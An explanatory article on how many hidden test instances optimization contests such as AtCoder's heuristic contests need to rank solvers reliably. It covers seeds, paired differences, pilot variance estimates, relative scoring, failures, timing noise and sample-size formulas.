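# How many hidden test instances are needed to rank optimization programs reliably

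## Hidden instances, seeds and scores in optimization contests

A heuristic optimization contest ranks programs by the quality of their answers to a problem that nobody can solve perfectly in the time allowed. Each contestant writes a program, for instance one that plans delivery routes. The organiser runs every program on the same hidden inputs and ranks the programs by total score. One of the largest series is the AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC), run by the Japanese company AtCoder. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests AI systems on past AHC problems, reports that AtCoder holds 10 to 18 of these contests a year, each with about 1,000 entrants.

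AI developers also enter these contests. In 2025, the programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly won the heuristic division of AtCoder's World Tour Finals against 11 other people and an OpenAI model. An OpenAI model won a year later, Understanding AI reported in *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*.

Optimization contests rank programs on a limited number of inputs, from a handful to several thousand. Two close competitors might have finished in the opposite order on a different draw of inputs. Estimating how likely that is requires statistics and a careful look at what the organiser measured.

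### Scoring without a known optimum

AtCoder's *Introduction to Heuristics Contest* explained to beginners that ordinary programming contests usually ask for an optimal solution, but that for many problems the optimum is hard to find, so the aim is a solution as good as possible. Many of these problems are NP-hard, which means in practice that no known method finds the best answer to every large input in a reasonable time.

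The organiser does not know the optimum either, so nobody can mark an answer right or wrong. Instead, a scoring program checks that the answer obeys the rules and then computes a number from it, such as the length of a route, using a formula called the objective function. This number is enough to rank answers, but not to measure how far the best one is from the optimum. Imajuku and colleagues note that participants frequently beat the best in-contest score by continuing to work on their programs afterwards.

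An *instance* is one input to the problem, such as one map with one list of deliveries. Organisers rarely write instances by hand. They write a generator, a program that expands a number (the *seed*) into a long stream of random-looking numbers and uses them to fill in the map and the deliveries. The same seed always gives the same instance. In AHC problems, a single seed is enough to build an instance, although some generators also accept adjustable settings. "Number of seeds" and "number of instances" therefore mean the same thing here. A contestant's program, the *solver*, may also draw random numbers while it runs, but these are unrelated to the instance's seed.

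### A delivery problem: AHC006

AtCoder (2021) ran AHC006 on 14 November 2021 as a four-hour contest with one task, "Food Delivery", and a limit of two seconds of running time per instance. The service area is a square with coordinates from 0 to 800 and the office at its centre, (400, 400). Each instance has 1,000 orders, each with a restaurant and a destination. The generator draws all four coordinates of an order uniformly from the integers 0 to 800, and draws again if the restaurant and destination are less than 100 apart. Distances are Manhattan distances, the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap.

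The solver picks exactly 50 of the 1,000 orders and outputs a route that starts and ends at the office and reaches every chosen restaurant before the matching destination. The courier can carry any number of meals at once, so the route may pass ten restaurants before the first delivery. There are nearly 10^85 ways to choose the 50 orders, before any question of the sequence in which to visit them. If T is the total length of the route, the instance earns

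score = round(10^8 / (1000 + T)).

A route of length 4,000 earns 20,000 points, and shortening it to 3,900 raises the score to 20,408. Shortening a route of 9,000 by the same 100 units raises the score from 10,000 to only 10,101. (These lengths are invented.) The formula therefore gives more weight to instances on which short routes exist. A percentage change in score also differs from the percentage change in route length, because of the constant 1,000 in the denominator. Shortening the 4,000 route by 1%, for example, raises the score by about 0.8%.

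A submission's score was the sum of its scores on 100 instances, and failing any one instance made the total zero. Contestants were ranked by their highest-scoring submission, with ties going to whoever had submitted earlier. AtCoder ran no further tests after the contest.

Contestants knew how the instances were generated but not which ones AtCoder would use. This secrecy kept them from spending the full four hours computing good routes for those instances and submitting a program that merely looked the answers up. Such a program would top the ranking but be useless on new orders. It would also easily fit within the size limit. A route has 100 stops besides the office, and a list of order numbers describes it in at most 500 characters. The answers to all 100 instances would therefore take up about 50,000 characters, roughly a tenth of the 512 KiB that ALE-Bench allows for a source file.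 In Google's former Hash Code contest, by contrast, teams received the inputs and submitted outputs, so they were graded on their answers to those particular inputs and didn't need a program that could handle new ones.

Publishing the generator keeps only the hidden instances themselves secret, so it also lets contestants produce as many practice instances as they like from the same distribution and test their programs at home.

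### Short and long contests

AHC contests have a short format of about four hours and a long format of one to two weeks. In both, according to Imajuku and colleagues, a submission promptly receives a score on a hidden *provisional set* of 50 to 300 instances, which determines the ranking contestants see during the contest. The *final set* determines the official ranking. In short contests the two sets are usually identical, as in AHC006. In long contests AtCoder runs the solvers again on a larger set of new instances, typically thousands, and calls this the system test.

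For AHC066, a ten-day contest in 2026, AtCoder stated that no provisional input would appear in the system test and that only a contestant's last submission that compiled would take part. The rule goes back to AtCoder's first contest in the series. Contestants had to wait at least 30 minutes between submissions, so each could make about 480 attempts at the provisional set, and some of the points gained there may come from a lucky fit to those instances. Machine time is still a plausible reason to keep the provisional set small. A thousand instances at two seconds each take more than half an hour when run one after another, and a thousand entrants each want feedback many times.

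A contest's length does not reliably indicate its rules. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* lasted two days, and AtCoder still re-scored the solvers on additional, fresh inputs. Topcoder has run a contest that averaged only two test cases for the overall score. Judging a ranking requires knowing how many instances determined the final order and whether contestants had already received feedback from them.

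Some contests also convert raw scores to relative scores before adding them up. In AHC016, AtCoder divided each score by the best score any participant had reached on the same instance. In AHC017, where lower raw scores were better, it divided the lowest score on each instance by the participant's own. In AHC025, it used only the participant's rank on each instance. Relative scoring keeps a few high-scoring instances from dominating the total, but it also makes a program's total depend on who else entered.

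### From a total to an estimate

A solver's *true mean score* is its average score over every instance the generator could produce. There are too many instances to test them all, but the average over a random sample estimates the true mean. A total over 100 instances is 100 times their average, so it gives the same information.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how good such an estimate is. Two solvers, A and B, run on the same five instances.

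| Instance | Solver A | Solver B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,000 | 20,100 | +1,100 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 22,100 | +100 |
| 3 | 18,000 | 17,100 | −900 |
| 4 | 21,000 | 20,100 | −900 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 21,100 | +1,100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,500 | +500 |

Solver A averages 20,000, and the *standard deviation* measures how far its scores typically fall from that average. The squared distances of the scores from the average add up to 10,000,000. Dividing that sum by 4, which is one less than the number of instances, gives 2,500,000. The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 1,581.

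The *standard error* is the typical distance between the average over a sample of a given size and the true mean. For n independently drawn instances, it equals the standard deviation across individual instances divided by the square root of n, here 1,581/√5, or about 707. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many instances.

A 95% *confidence interval* extends a multiple of the standard error either side of the sample mean. The multiple is about 2 for a hundred or more instances and 2.78 for only five, because five scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. For Solver A, the interval runs from about 18,040 to 21,960. 95% confidence means that if an organiser drew many sets of instances and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true mean. This assumes that the instances are independent draws from the generator and, with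 a sample as small as five, that the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

The same arithmetic works on the last column of the table, which lists *paired differences*, the score of one solver minus the score of the other on the same instance. The differences average +100, which is 0.5% of solver A's mean, and their standard deviation is 1,000, or 5% of that mean. The interval runs from about −1,140 to +1,340. With 100 instances, as many as AHC006 used, and the same average difference and spread, the interval would shrink to roughly −100 to +300, which still contains zero.

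### Who won, and who is better

Solver B won this invented contest because it scored 500 points more than solver A on the organiser's five instances, and under the rules the higher total won. Statistical uncertainty doesn't change that result. However, the estimate in the table is too imprecise to show whether B would score higher or lower than A on new instances.

Both questions are legitimate, and an organiser awarding prizes needs to answer only the first. It is a mistake to present the answer to one as the answer to the other. Sakana AI reported that its AI system ALE-Agent took first place in AHC058, ahead of 804 human participants, which is a contest result. The company also said that AI agents can now match or exceed top human experts in complex tasks that demand extended reasoning. That is a bold estimate, because it extends beyond new instances of the AHC058 problem to other kinds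 of problems. It may well be correct, but the first-place finish alone does not establish it.

### Where chance enters

The most obvious source of chance is which instances are drawn. One solver may do especially well when many orders lie close to the office, and another when they are scattered. A set of 100 instances can happen to contain more of one kind than the generator produces on average.

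Chance also enters through *solver randomness*, the variation in a solver's score when it runs again on the same instance. Many strong solvers use simulated annealing, a method that makes small random changes to an answer, keeps the improvements, and sometimes accepts a worse answer to avoid getting stuck. Two runs can therefore end in different routes. Even a solver that makes the same random choices each time can score differently if it searches until its two seconds are up, because a slightly slower machine completes fewer steps. Imajuku and colleagues acknowledge that results can depend on hardware, so they prescribe a processor matching AtCoder's. Computing time affected scores more directly in the Topcoder contest with two test cases, where the formula divided the score by the square of that time, so a run that took 5% longer for the same answer lost about 9% of its points.

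Each hidden instance adds a new draw from the generator and a new run of the solver. With a larger hidden set, good and bad luck in the draws and runs tend to average out.

Adding hidden instances does not reduce the remaining source of variation, which is the solver that a person or an AI system happened to produce. In experiments by Imajuku and colleagues, ALE-Agent wrote about 1,000 candidate programs for a problem within four hours and submitted one. If the agent started again from the same problem statement, it would write other candidates and submit another solver, which might be much better or much worse. People vary too, since a contestant may find the decisive idea in the first hour or miss it altogether. An *agent run* is one complete attempt by an AI system that ends in one submitted solver, and a contest normally includes only one run. Ten thousand hidden instances would measure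 that one solver very precisely but would not show how the next run would turn out. The variation between runs hardly matters to a delivery company that will only ever use the submitted program, but it matters a great deal to a claim that the AI system is better than human contestants.

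## Measuring how much scores vary from instance to instance

The spread of paired differences determines how precisely a contest can compare two solvers, and an organiser can measure it before the contest starts. A pilot with two solvers and 30 instances takes a few minutes of computing. It should include some repeated runs, because the spread has two causes. Each solver has strengths and weaknesses on particular instances, and its score also varies between runs. Extra instances average out both, while extra runs on the same instances average out only the variation between runs.

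### The parts of a score

The score from one run of a solver on one instance is a sum of four parts:

score = solver mean + instance difficulty + solver-by-instance interaction + solver randomness

The solver mean is the solver's true mean score. Instance difficulty is how much higher or lower solvers in general score on this instance than on average. In AHC006, a map with many restaurants and destinations close together would raise every solver's score. The *interaction* is the remaining effect specific to this solver on this instance, for example because its search method works unusually well on clustered orders. Solver randomness is the part of the score that changes from run to run.

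Campelo and Wanner (2019), in *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms*, use a similar three-part model, in which one leftover term holds both the interaction and the randomness. Separating these two requires running each solver more than once on the same instance, because only the randomness changes between those runs.

Subtracting solver B's score from solver A's on the same instance gives

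difference = (mean of A − mean of B) + (interaction of A − interaction of B) + (randomness of A − randomness of B).

An instance's difficulty affects both solvers' scores, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In the invented five-instance table above, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 2.5 million for solver A's scores and 3.5 million for solver B's. If each solver had run on a separate set of instances, the variance of the difference would be the sum, 6 million. The variance of the paired differences is only 1 million, so separate sets would need six times as many instances for the same precision.

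Paired differences cancel difficulty completely only if it adds the same number of points to both scores. On many problems, difficulty multiplies both scores instead. If A scores 2% more than B on every instance, it leads by 20 points where B scores 1,000 and by 200 where B scores 10,000. The paired differences then still depend partly on difficulty, and this dependence becomes part of the model's interaction term.

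### Running a pilot

The following procedure estimates the parts that matter for a comparison.

1. Generate about 30 instances from seeds that will not appear in the hidden set.
2. Choose two or more solvers close to the expected standard of the leaders, such as strong entries to a similar earlier contest.
3. Run every solver twice on every instance, with the contest's machines and time limit and a new random seed for each run.
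4. Convert the results to the points that the contest will add up, and express them as a percentage of the average score.
5. For each solver and instance, square the difference between the two runs and halve it. The average over all instances is that solver's run variance.
6. For each pair of solvers, average the two runs on each instance, subtract one average from the other, and compute the variance of the 30 differences.
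7. Subtract half of the pair's combined run variance from the result of step 6. The remainder is the interaction variance of the pair, or zero if the subtraction gives a negative number.

Step 7 is necessary because averaging two runs only halves the run variance. Suppose that solver A's run variance is 4 and solver B's is 5, in squared percent, and that the variance in step 6 is 20.5. The combined run variance is 9, and half of it, 4.5, remains after averaging, so the interaction variance is 20.5 − 4.5 = 16. If each solver ran only once per instance, the paired differences would have a variance of 16 + 9 = 25, or a standard deviation of 5% of the mean score.

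The interaction variance depends on which solvers are compared. Two versions of the same program tend to do well on the same maps, so their interaction variance is small, while the gap between a route planner built on simulated annealing and one that builds routes greedily may vary a lot from map to map. Campelo and Wanner observe that different algorithms rarely have equal variances, which is one of their reasons for analysing pairs separately instead of pooling them into one estimate. Four solvers give six pairs, each with its own variance, and an organiser who doesn't yet know which programs will finish close together should plan with one of the larger values.

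Thirty instances give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, the standard error of this estimate is about 1/√(2(n − 1)) of its value, which is 13% for n = 30. A measured standard deviation of 5% then has a 95% confidence interval of about 4.0% to 6.7%. Halving the standard error takes about 120 instances. The interaction variance is even less certain, because the procedure calculates it by subtracting one estimate from another. In the invented pilot, its standard error is about 5.5, a third of the estimated 16.

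### More instances or more runs

Once the pilot has supplied the two variances, they predict the precision of any design. Write V_int for the pair's interaction variance and V_run for its combined run variance. Averaging r runs of each solver on an instance divides V_run by r and leaves V_int unchanged. Averaging over n independently drawn instances then divides everything by n:

variance of the mean paired difference = (V_int + V_run / r) / n.

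The standard error is the square root of this. With the invented values V_int = 16 and V_run = 9, an organiser who can afford 100 runs of each solver has these options:

| Instances | Runs of each solver per instance | Standard error, % of mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.30 |

All four designs use the same computing time. With 20 instances, the standard error cannot fall below √(16/20), or 0.89%, however many runs are made, because the 20 maps might suit one solver better than the generator's maps do on average.

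If N = n × r is the total number of runs per solver, the variance can be rewritten as V_int/n + V_run/N. For a fixed N, the second term is constant and the first is smallest when n is as large as possible, which means one run on each of N instances. Campelo and Takahashi (2018) report in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* that Mauro Birattari, who studies the design of experiments on heuristics, showed this for estimates of a solver's mean performance. *Experiments on Metaheuristics*, by Chiarandini, Paquete and colleagues, also recommends one run per instance for comparing two solvers with a fixed total number of runs.

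The advantage can be small. If the interaction variance were 1 and the run variance 24 (again invented), 100 instances run once would still give 0.50%, and 20 instances run five times would give 0.54%. The rule also assumes that a new instance is at least as easy to get as another run on an old one. That is true when a generator produces the instances, but not when someone has to collect them from a delivery company's records.

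Analysts can also make the mistake of treating repeated runs on the same instance as independent observations. Twenty instances with five runs each produce 100 differences. In the invented example, entering all 100 into the standard error formula would give about 0.50%, when the correct figure is 0.94%. A nominal 95% confidence interval would then contain the true difference only about 70% of the time. Statisticians call this mistake *pseudoreplication*. Campelo and Wanner stress that the effective sample size for such a comparison is the number of instances, regardless of the number of runs. The safe method is to average the runs on each instance first, then analyse the 20 resulting differences.

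Repeated runs are still needed in the pilot to separate run noise from interaction. Campelo and Takahashi point out that one run per instance gives very little information about how a solver behaves on any particular instance, so a developer who wants to know why a solver fails on clustered maps should run it several times on some of them. For a fixed total number of runs on an instance, dividing them in proportion to the two solvers' run standard deviations gives the most precise comparison, so the noisier solver should get more runs.

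Repeats also matter if the instances are the whole population of interest. A company that plans routes in the same 20 depots every day does not need to generalise to a 21st. The interaction is then part of what it wants to measure, and only run noise remains as a source of error. With the invented numbers, five runs on each of the 20 depots give a standard error of √(9/100), or 0.30%, for the average difference across those depots. (Repeats of a finished solver do not measure the variation between agent runs.)

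Chiarandini and colleagues also recommend running both programs with the same random seed on the same instance. If the programs use their random numbers in a similar way, the random variation partly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This probably works best for two versions of one program. Two unrelated programs would use the same random numbers for different decisions, so there is little reason to expect those numbers to affect their scores in the same way.

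### Raw sums and the effective number of instances

The pilot should use the points that the contest adds up, because the scoring rule can change the spread as much as the solvers do. Under a raw sum, instances with large scores weigh more. Suppose that the percentage difference between A and B varies equally on every instance, with variance V, and that w_i is the typical score on instance i. The difference between the totals, as a share of the total score, is a weighted average of the percentage differences, and its variance is

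V × (sum of w_i²) / (sum of w_i)².

With equal weights this reduces to V/n. In general, the hidden set is as informative as an equally weighted one with

effective number of instances = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Take 100 instances of which 10 have ten times the weight of the others. The weights add up to 10 × 10 + 90 × 1 = 190, and their squares add up to 10 × 100 + 90 × 1 = 1,090. The effective number is 36,100/1,090, or about 33. The ten heavy instances supply more than half of the total, and a paired standard deviation of 5% now gives a standard error of 0.87% instead of 0.50%. (All these numbers are invented.)

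An equivalent formula is n/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Moderate differences in scale therefore lose little information. In the invented table above, solver A's scores ranged from 18,000 to 22,000, which makes c about 0.08, so a hundred instances with that spread would still count as 99 equally weighted ones. The loss becomes serious when scores grow with problem size and the generator mixes small and large problems, such as maps with 10 orders and maps with 1,000.

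An organiser may deliberately give large maps more weight because they matter more in practice. Such a contest needs more instances to reach the same precision as one with equal weights.

### Relative scores and ranks

Scoring each entrant relative to the best one on that instance, as in AHC016 and AHC017, puts the instances on a common scale. The best entrant on an instance gets 1 whether its raw score was a hundred or a million. In the invented example, this would raise the effective number of instances from 33 back towards 100.

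The cost is that the order of two entrants can depend on a third. In this invented contest, higher scores are better and there are only two instances:

| Instance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 200 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 10 |

If only A and B enter, the best scores are 100 and 60. A earns 1 + 50/60, or 1.83, and B earns 80/100 + 1, or 1.80, so A wins. If C also enters, the best score on the first instance becomes 200. A's total drops to 1.33 and B's to 1.40, so B finishes ahead of A, although neither program has changed. C earns 1.17 and comes last. C's high score reduces A's lead over B on the first instance from 0.20 to 0.10, while B's lead on the second stays at 0.17. In raw points, A would beat B by 150 to 140 regardless of which other programs entered.

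This matters when someone adds an AI system to the results of a past contest. For problems with relative scoring, Imajuku and colleagues recompute the relative scores from the raw scores of the AI system and all the human participants. If the AI system sets a new best score on some instances, the humans' relative scores on those instances fall, which can change the humans' ranking. When two AI systems are added separately, their relative scores can be based on different best scores, so their totals are not exactly comparable. A direct comparison should rescore both systems from their raw scores using a common standard.

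Scoring by rank, as in AHC025, ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose, again with invented figures, that A scores 1% more than B on nine instances out of ten and 20% less on the tenth. A then averages 1.1% less than B, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, but if only the two of them enter, A has the better average rank. The scoring rule determines which solver counts as better, so a larger hidden set would only make the result under each rule more certain.

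Ranks limit the influence of any single instance, because a program can't lose more places than there are other entrants. They can also magnify tiny differences. A score that is 0.1% worse may lower a program by one place on an instance where the entrants' scores are far apart, and by 50 places where they are close together. The spread of the paired differences in rank therefore depends on which other programs are entered. As with relative scores, extra entrants can reverse the order of A and B, for instance by ranking between them mainly on the instances where B is ahead.

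A pilot for such a contest needs a stand-in field, which can be a few dozen past entries or variants of a reference solver. The organiser can compute each solver's relative scores or ranks against this field and then take paired differences. The real field will be larger and probably stronger, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation without the best few stand-ins. If the variance changes substantially, the pilot's estimate is a weak basis for planning. Once the real field is complete, each instance still gives an independent paired difference for that field, so the formulas above still apply.

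### Skewed scores

A few very bad results can account for much of the variance, and a small pilot may miss them all. In *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling on the Benchmarking and Configuration*, Vermetten, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied this with versions of one optimizer that differed only in their settings. They ran each version 200 times on each of 24 standard test functions for numerical optimization. They then simulated smaller experiments by drawing between 2 and 50 of each version's 200 results, picking the version with the best average, and comparing it with the version that was best over all 200 runs. They repeated this 5,000 times for every function and sample size.

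Larger samples always helped, but even with 50 runs, the chosen version could be 10% or more worse than the best one on some functions. On one of these functions, every version had a small share of very poor runs, so a version looked better than it was if its sample happened to contain none of them. Vermetten and colleagues concluded that 15 runs, the number recommended by the widely used testing platform COCO, can be too few to rank optimizers reliably.

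Their experiment used one fixed instance of each function, so all the variation came from solver randomness. They also picked the best of 33 versions, which makes the winner more likely to have been lucky than if they had compared only two. The percentages therefore do not apply to a contest with hundreds of different instances, but the mechanism does, because a small sample can miss rare bad instances just as it can miss rare bad runs.

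Heavy tails also make the pilot's standard deviation less reliable. The 13% uncertainty for 30 instances assumed a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. (Kurtosis measures how much of the variance comes from extreme values.) If the paired differences have a kurtosis of 9, the uncertainty roughly doubles to 26%. A plot of the 30 differences is a simple way to check whether one or two of them account for most of the variance. If they do, the organiser should run more instances before relying on the estimate.

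Skew in the individual scores matters less than it may seem when comparing solvers. Campelo and Wanner note that the usual paired test requires only that the differences be approximately bell-shaped, and that a large enough sample removes even this requirement. Analysts can also take logarithms or use rank-based tests, which reduce the influence of extreme values, but these methods do not directly compare mean raw scores. If a contest adds up raw scores, a solver's very bad results count in full, and an analysis that reduces their influence may favour a solver with a lower true mean.

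### Failures

The most extreme bad results are crashes, illegal answers and timeouts, and contests penalize them differently. In AHC006, one failed instance reduced the whole submission's score to zero. In AHC016, according to AtCoder's *Clarifications*, a submission with failed instances would show an absolute score of zero, but the standings would still add up its relative scores on the instances it passed.

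Under the AHC016 rule, a failure costs one instance's score, which in a set of 100 is about 1% of the total, or twice the invented true gap of 0.5%. Even rare failures also add a lot of variance. Suppose solver A never fails and solver B fails on one instance in a hundred, independently of everything else. Each failure lowers B's score on that instance by 100%, which adds about 0.01 × 100² = 100 to the variance of the paired differences. This raises the variance from the invented 25 to roughly 125, and the standard deviation from 5% to about 11%. A pilot of 30 instances would have a 74% chance (0.99^30) of containing no failures.

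The size of the hidden set has a different effect under the AHC006 rule. A solver that fails on one instance in a thousand has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 100 instances and a 95% chance in 3,000, so enlarging the set would make its elimination nearly certain. AHC006 softened the rule by counting each contestant's best submission, so people who saw a zero could fix the program and submit again. They could not do this in a long contest whose final test includes only the last submission.

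Failure rates need a separate check with many more runs than the rest of the pilot. If a program completes 30 instances without a failure, its failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand, at the same confidence, takes about 3,000 instances without a failure.

### Timing noise

Many failures depend on the speed of the machine. In AHC003, some submissions that had stayed within the time limit in the provisional test exceeded it in the final test. AtCoder found two causes. Its cloud machines were not completely identical, which changed the running time of some submissions by a few percent. The final test also ran many programs at once, which slowed most submissions by a few percent. AtCoder judged the affected submissions again, but said it would not do so in future contests. It advised contestants to leave some spare time, or to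 have the program measure its own running time and stop before the limit.

A 3% slowdown affects some programs more than others. Under a two-second limit, a hypothetical solver that always performs the same number of search steps and normally takes 1.95 seconds would now take 2.01 seconds and fail. A solver that checks the clock and stops at 1.95 seconds would still finish in time but complete about 3% fewer steps, so its score would probably fall only slightly. ALE-Bench measures time as the larger of processor time and elapsed time, so a program can also lose time while it waits for a busy machine. Imajuku and colleagues therefore advise against running more solvers in parallel than the machine has physical processor cores.

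Timing noise can also break the assumption that errors are independent across instances. If one solver always runs on a slightly slower machine, this worsens all its scores, and averaging over 10,000 instances does not remove the error. The standard error formula does not include this error, and paired differences do not cancel it, because it affects only one of the two solvers. Organisers can prevent most of the problem by assigning runs to machines at random and by running the competing solvers on each instance close together in time, under the same load. The pilot should also use that load, since a solver that never fails on an idle machine may still fail in the final test.

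## How many seeds separate two close competitors

Once a pilot has measured the spread of the paired differences, an organiser can calculate how many instances a comparison needs. In the running example, which uses invented numbers, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 5% of the mean score, and solver B's true mean score is 0.5% higher than solver A's. The organiser needs about 785 instances for an 80% chance of demonstrating that B is better, but only about 271 for a 95% chance that B finishes ahead of A.

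### The sample-size formula

The *significance level* of a statistical test is the probability that it finds a difference between two equally good solvers. Organisers usually set it at 5%. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a true gap of a given size, and a common target is 80%.

If the two solvers are equally good, their average paired difference lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero 95% of the time. The observed average is therefore significant at the 5% level only when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The test is two-sided because a large lead for either solver counts.

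Now suppose that B is better. The observed averages then scatter around the true gap instead of zero, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.842 standard errors below the gap. The test has 80% power if this point coincides with the threshold for declaring a difference, which means that

gap = (1.96 + 0.842) × standard error.

The standard error is the standard deviation of the paired differences divided by √n. Solving for n gives

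n = ((z for significance + z for power) × standard deviation of paired differences / gap)².

The z values, here 1.96 and 0.842, are the two multiples of the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for tests that ask language models questions.

With the invented numbers, n = (2.802 × 5 / 0.5)², or about 785 instances. Because the gap is squared, a gap of 0.1% needs 25 times as many, about 19,600. Stricter error rates increase n much less. Raising the power to 90% changes the second z value to 1.28 and n to about 1,050, while lowering the significance level to 1% changes the first z value to 2.58 and n to about 1,170. A one-sided test, which can only detect a lead by B, needs about 620 instances, but it is valid only if the analyst chose B before seeing any scores.

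The standard deviation is also squared in the sample-size formula, so an imprecise pilot estimate makes the planned sample size even less precise. If a pilot of 30 instances measures a standard deviation of 5%, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.7%, as calculated above, which corresponds to sample sizes from about 500 to 1,400.

For a fixed number of instances, the same formula gives the smallest gap that the test would detect with 80% power, which is 2.8 times the standard error. In the invented example, this gap is 1.4% for 100 instances and 0.26% for 3,000. A gap about 70% as large would still produce a significant result half the time.

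The detectable gap also depends on which two programs the organiser compares. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about videos, illustrates this with answers marked right or wrong. Two versions of a system can be told apart only by the questions that exactly one of them answers correctly. One technique raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points and another by 3.5, but for the same number of questions the 3.0-point gain was stronger evidence of a difference, because the two versions being compared disagreed much less often.

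### What pairing saves

The *correlation* between two solvers' scores measures how closely they rise and fall together from instance to instance. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in perfect proportion. The variance of the paired differences is

variance of A + variance of B − 2 × correlation × standard deviation of A × standard deviation of B.

Suppose that each solver's scores have a standard deviation of 20% of the mean and that the two solvers' scores have a correlation of 0.969. (These numbers are invented to match the running example.) The variance of the difference between their scores is 400 + 400 − 775 = 25, so the standard deviation is 5%. If each solver ran on its own set of instances, the scores would be uncorrelated and the variance of the difference would be 800. The organiser would then need about 25,000 instances for each solver instead of 785 shared ones.

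*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons generally and says they add power without extra runs. This holds in a contest, since every program runs on the same hidden set anyway, but the analyst needs the scores on individual instances. If a contest publishes only each solver's total and standard error, a reader who combines the two standard errors as if the scores were independent gets about 1.0% for the standard error of the difference at 785 instances, when the correct figure is 0.18%. A clear lead of 0.5% would then look like half a standard error. Miller recommends publishing the paired standard error and the correlation along with the scores.

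Miller's worked example contains a slip. Two models have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and the aim is to detect a difference of 0.03 with 80% power. Miller puts the variance of the paired difference at 1/9 and gets 969 questions. Under these assumptions, the formula above gives a variance of 1/12 and therefore about 727 questions.

Another mistake halves the sample size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that several standard tools make it easy to calculate a sample size from the variance of one system's scores and then multiply it by one minus the correlation, which leaves out the other system's variance. In the invented example, the organiser would plan about 390 instances and have roughly a 50% chance of detecting the gap instead of 80%.

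Planning from the standard deviation of the differences, which the pilot measures directly, is safer than planning from the correlation. When the correlation is close to 1, a small error in it greatly changes the number of instances required. With the same invented 20% spread, a correlation of 0.99 would require about 250 instances and one of 0.95 about 1,260.

### Finishing first and being shown to be better

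A contest has to put one of two solvers first, even if the evidence is weak. B finishes ahead whenever the average paired difference is above zero, with no margin required. If the average follows a bell curve, the probability of this is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below

gap × √n / standard deviation of paired differences.

This table compares it with the chance that a two-sided 5% test shows that B is better. The table uses the invented gap of 0.5% and standard deviation of 5%.

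| Instances | B finishes ahead | The test shows that B is better |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76% | 11% |
| 100 | 84% | 17% |
| 150 | 89% | 23% |
| 271 | 95% | 38% |
| 785 | 99.7% | 80% |

With 150 instances, the better solver usually wins, but the results usually won't be enough to demonstrate that it is better. That may satisfy an organiser who wants the prize to go to the right program, but someone who wants to publish the claim that B beats A needs several times as many instances.

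Small tests also overestimate the gaps they detect. In this invented example, an observed lead on 50 instances must be at least 1.4% to count as significant, which is almost three times the true gap.

Statisticians have studied the first goal since the 1950s under the name *ranking and selection*. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, trace the field's first procedure to Robert Bechhofer in 1954. His method runs every alternative the same number of times and simply selects the one with the highest average. When the alternatives have independent results with a common standard deviation σ, the required number for each is

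n = 2h²σ² / gap².

The multiplier h depends on the desired probability of a correct selection and on the number of alternatives. For two alternatives and a probability of 95%, it is 1.645. The term 2σ² is the variance of the difference between two independent scores, so for a paired comparison the organiser replaces it with the variance of the paired differences. The invented example then gives 1.645² × 25 / 0.5², or 271 instances. (More competitors require a larger h.)

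This is about a third of 785 because the method always picks a winner and never has to rule out that the solvers are equal. If they are identical, each has a 50% chance of being picked. If the true gap can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of instances guarantees a 95% chance of picking the better solver. Bechhofer therefore asked the experimenter to state an *indifference zone*, a gap so small that picking either solver would be acceptable. The 95% guarantee applies only to gaps at least that large.

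### Campelo and Takahashi's method

The demonstration goal also requires deciding which gaps matter. Campelo and Takahashi built their procedure for comparing two optimization algorithms around this decision. The experimenter first states the smallest relevant difference, in standard deviations of the paired differences. In the running example, the gap is 0.5% and the standard deviation is 5%, so the gap is 0.1 on this scale. Campelo and Takahashi argue that the choice must come before the experiment, because a large enough sample makes even a trivial difference statistically significant.

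The procedure then has these steps:

1. Choose the significance level and the power, and calculate the number of instances.
2. Draw that many instances at random from those available.
3. On each instance, run both algorithms a few times and estimate the standard error of the difference between their average results.
4. If it exceeds a chosen limit, add one run at a time, giving more runs to the algorithm with the more variable results. Stop when the standard error is below the limit or the runs reach a maximum.
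5. Record one average difference per instance and apply a paired t-test to these differences.
6. Check whether the assumptions of the test hold.

Step 1 uses a refined version of the formula above, which accounts for the standard deviation being an estimate. The refinement matters little except in small samples. For a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, it gives 34 instances instead of 32, and for the running example, 787 instead of 785.

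Campelo and Takahashi tried the method on two versions of MOEA/D, a program that searches for good compromises between several objectives. They set the smallest relevant difference at 0.5 standard deviations, with a 5% significance level and 80% power, so they needed only 34 of the 217 available instances. On each instance, each algorithm started with 15 runs, and the two together were limited to 200. On three instances, 200 runs were not enough to reach the desired accuracy. The newer version's average error was 37.9% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 13.7 percentage points.

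The second test used a fixed set of 200 scheduling problems, so the number of instances was already set. Based on a power calculation done before the experiment, the set would probably reveal a difference of 0.2 standard deviations but could miss one below 0.1. The test compared a simulated annealing program that uses six kinds of changes to a schedule with a version that uses only five of them. The full program's schedules were 36.1% shorter, plus or minus 1.9 percentage points.

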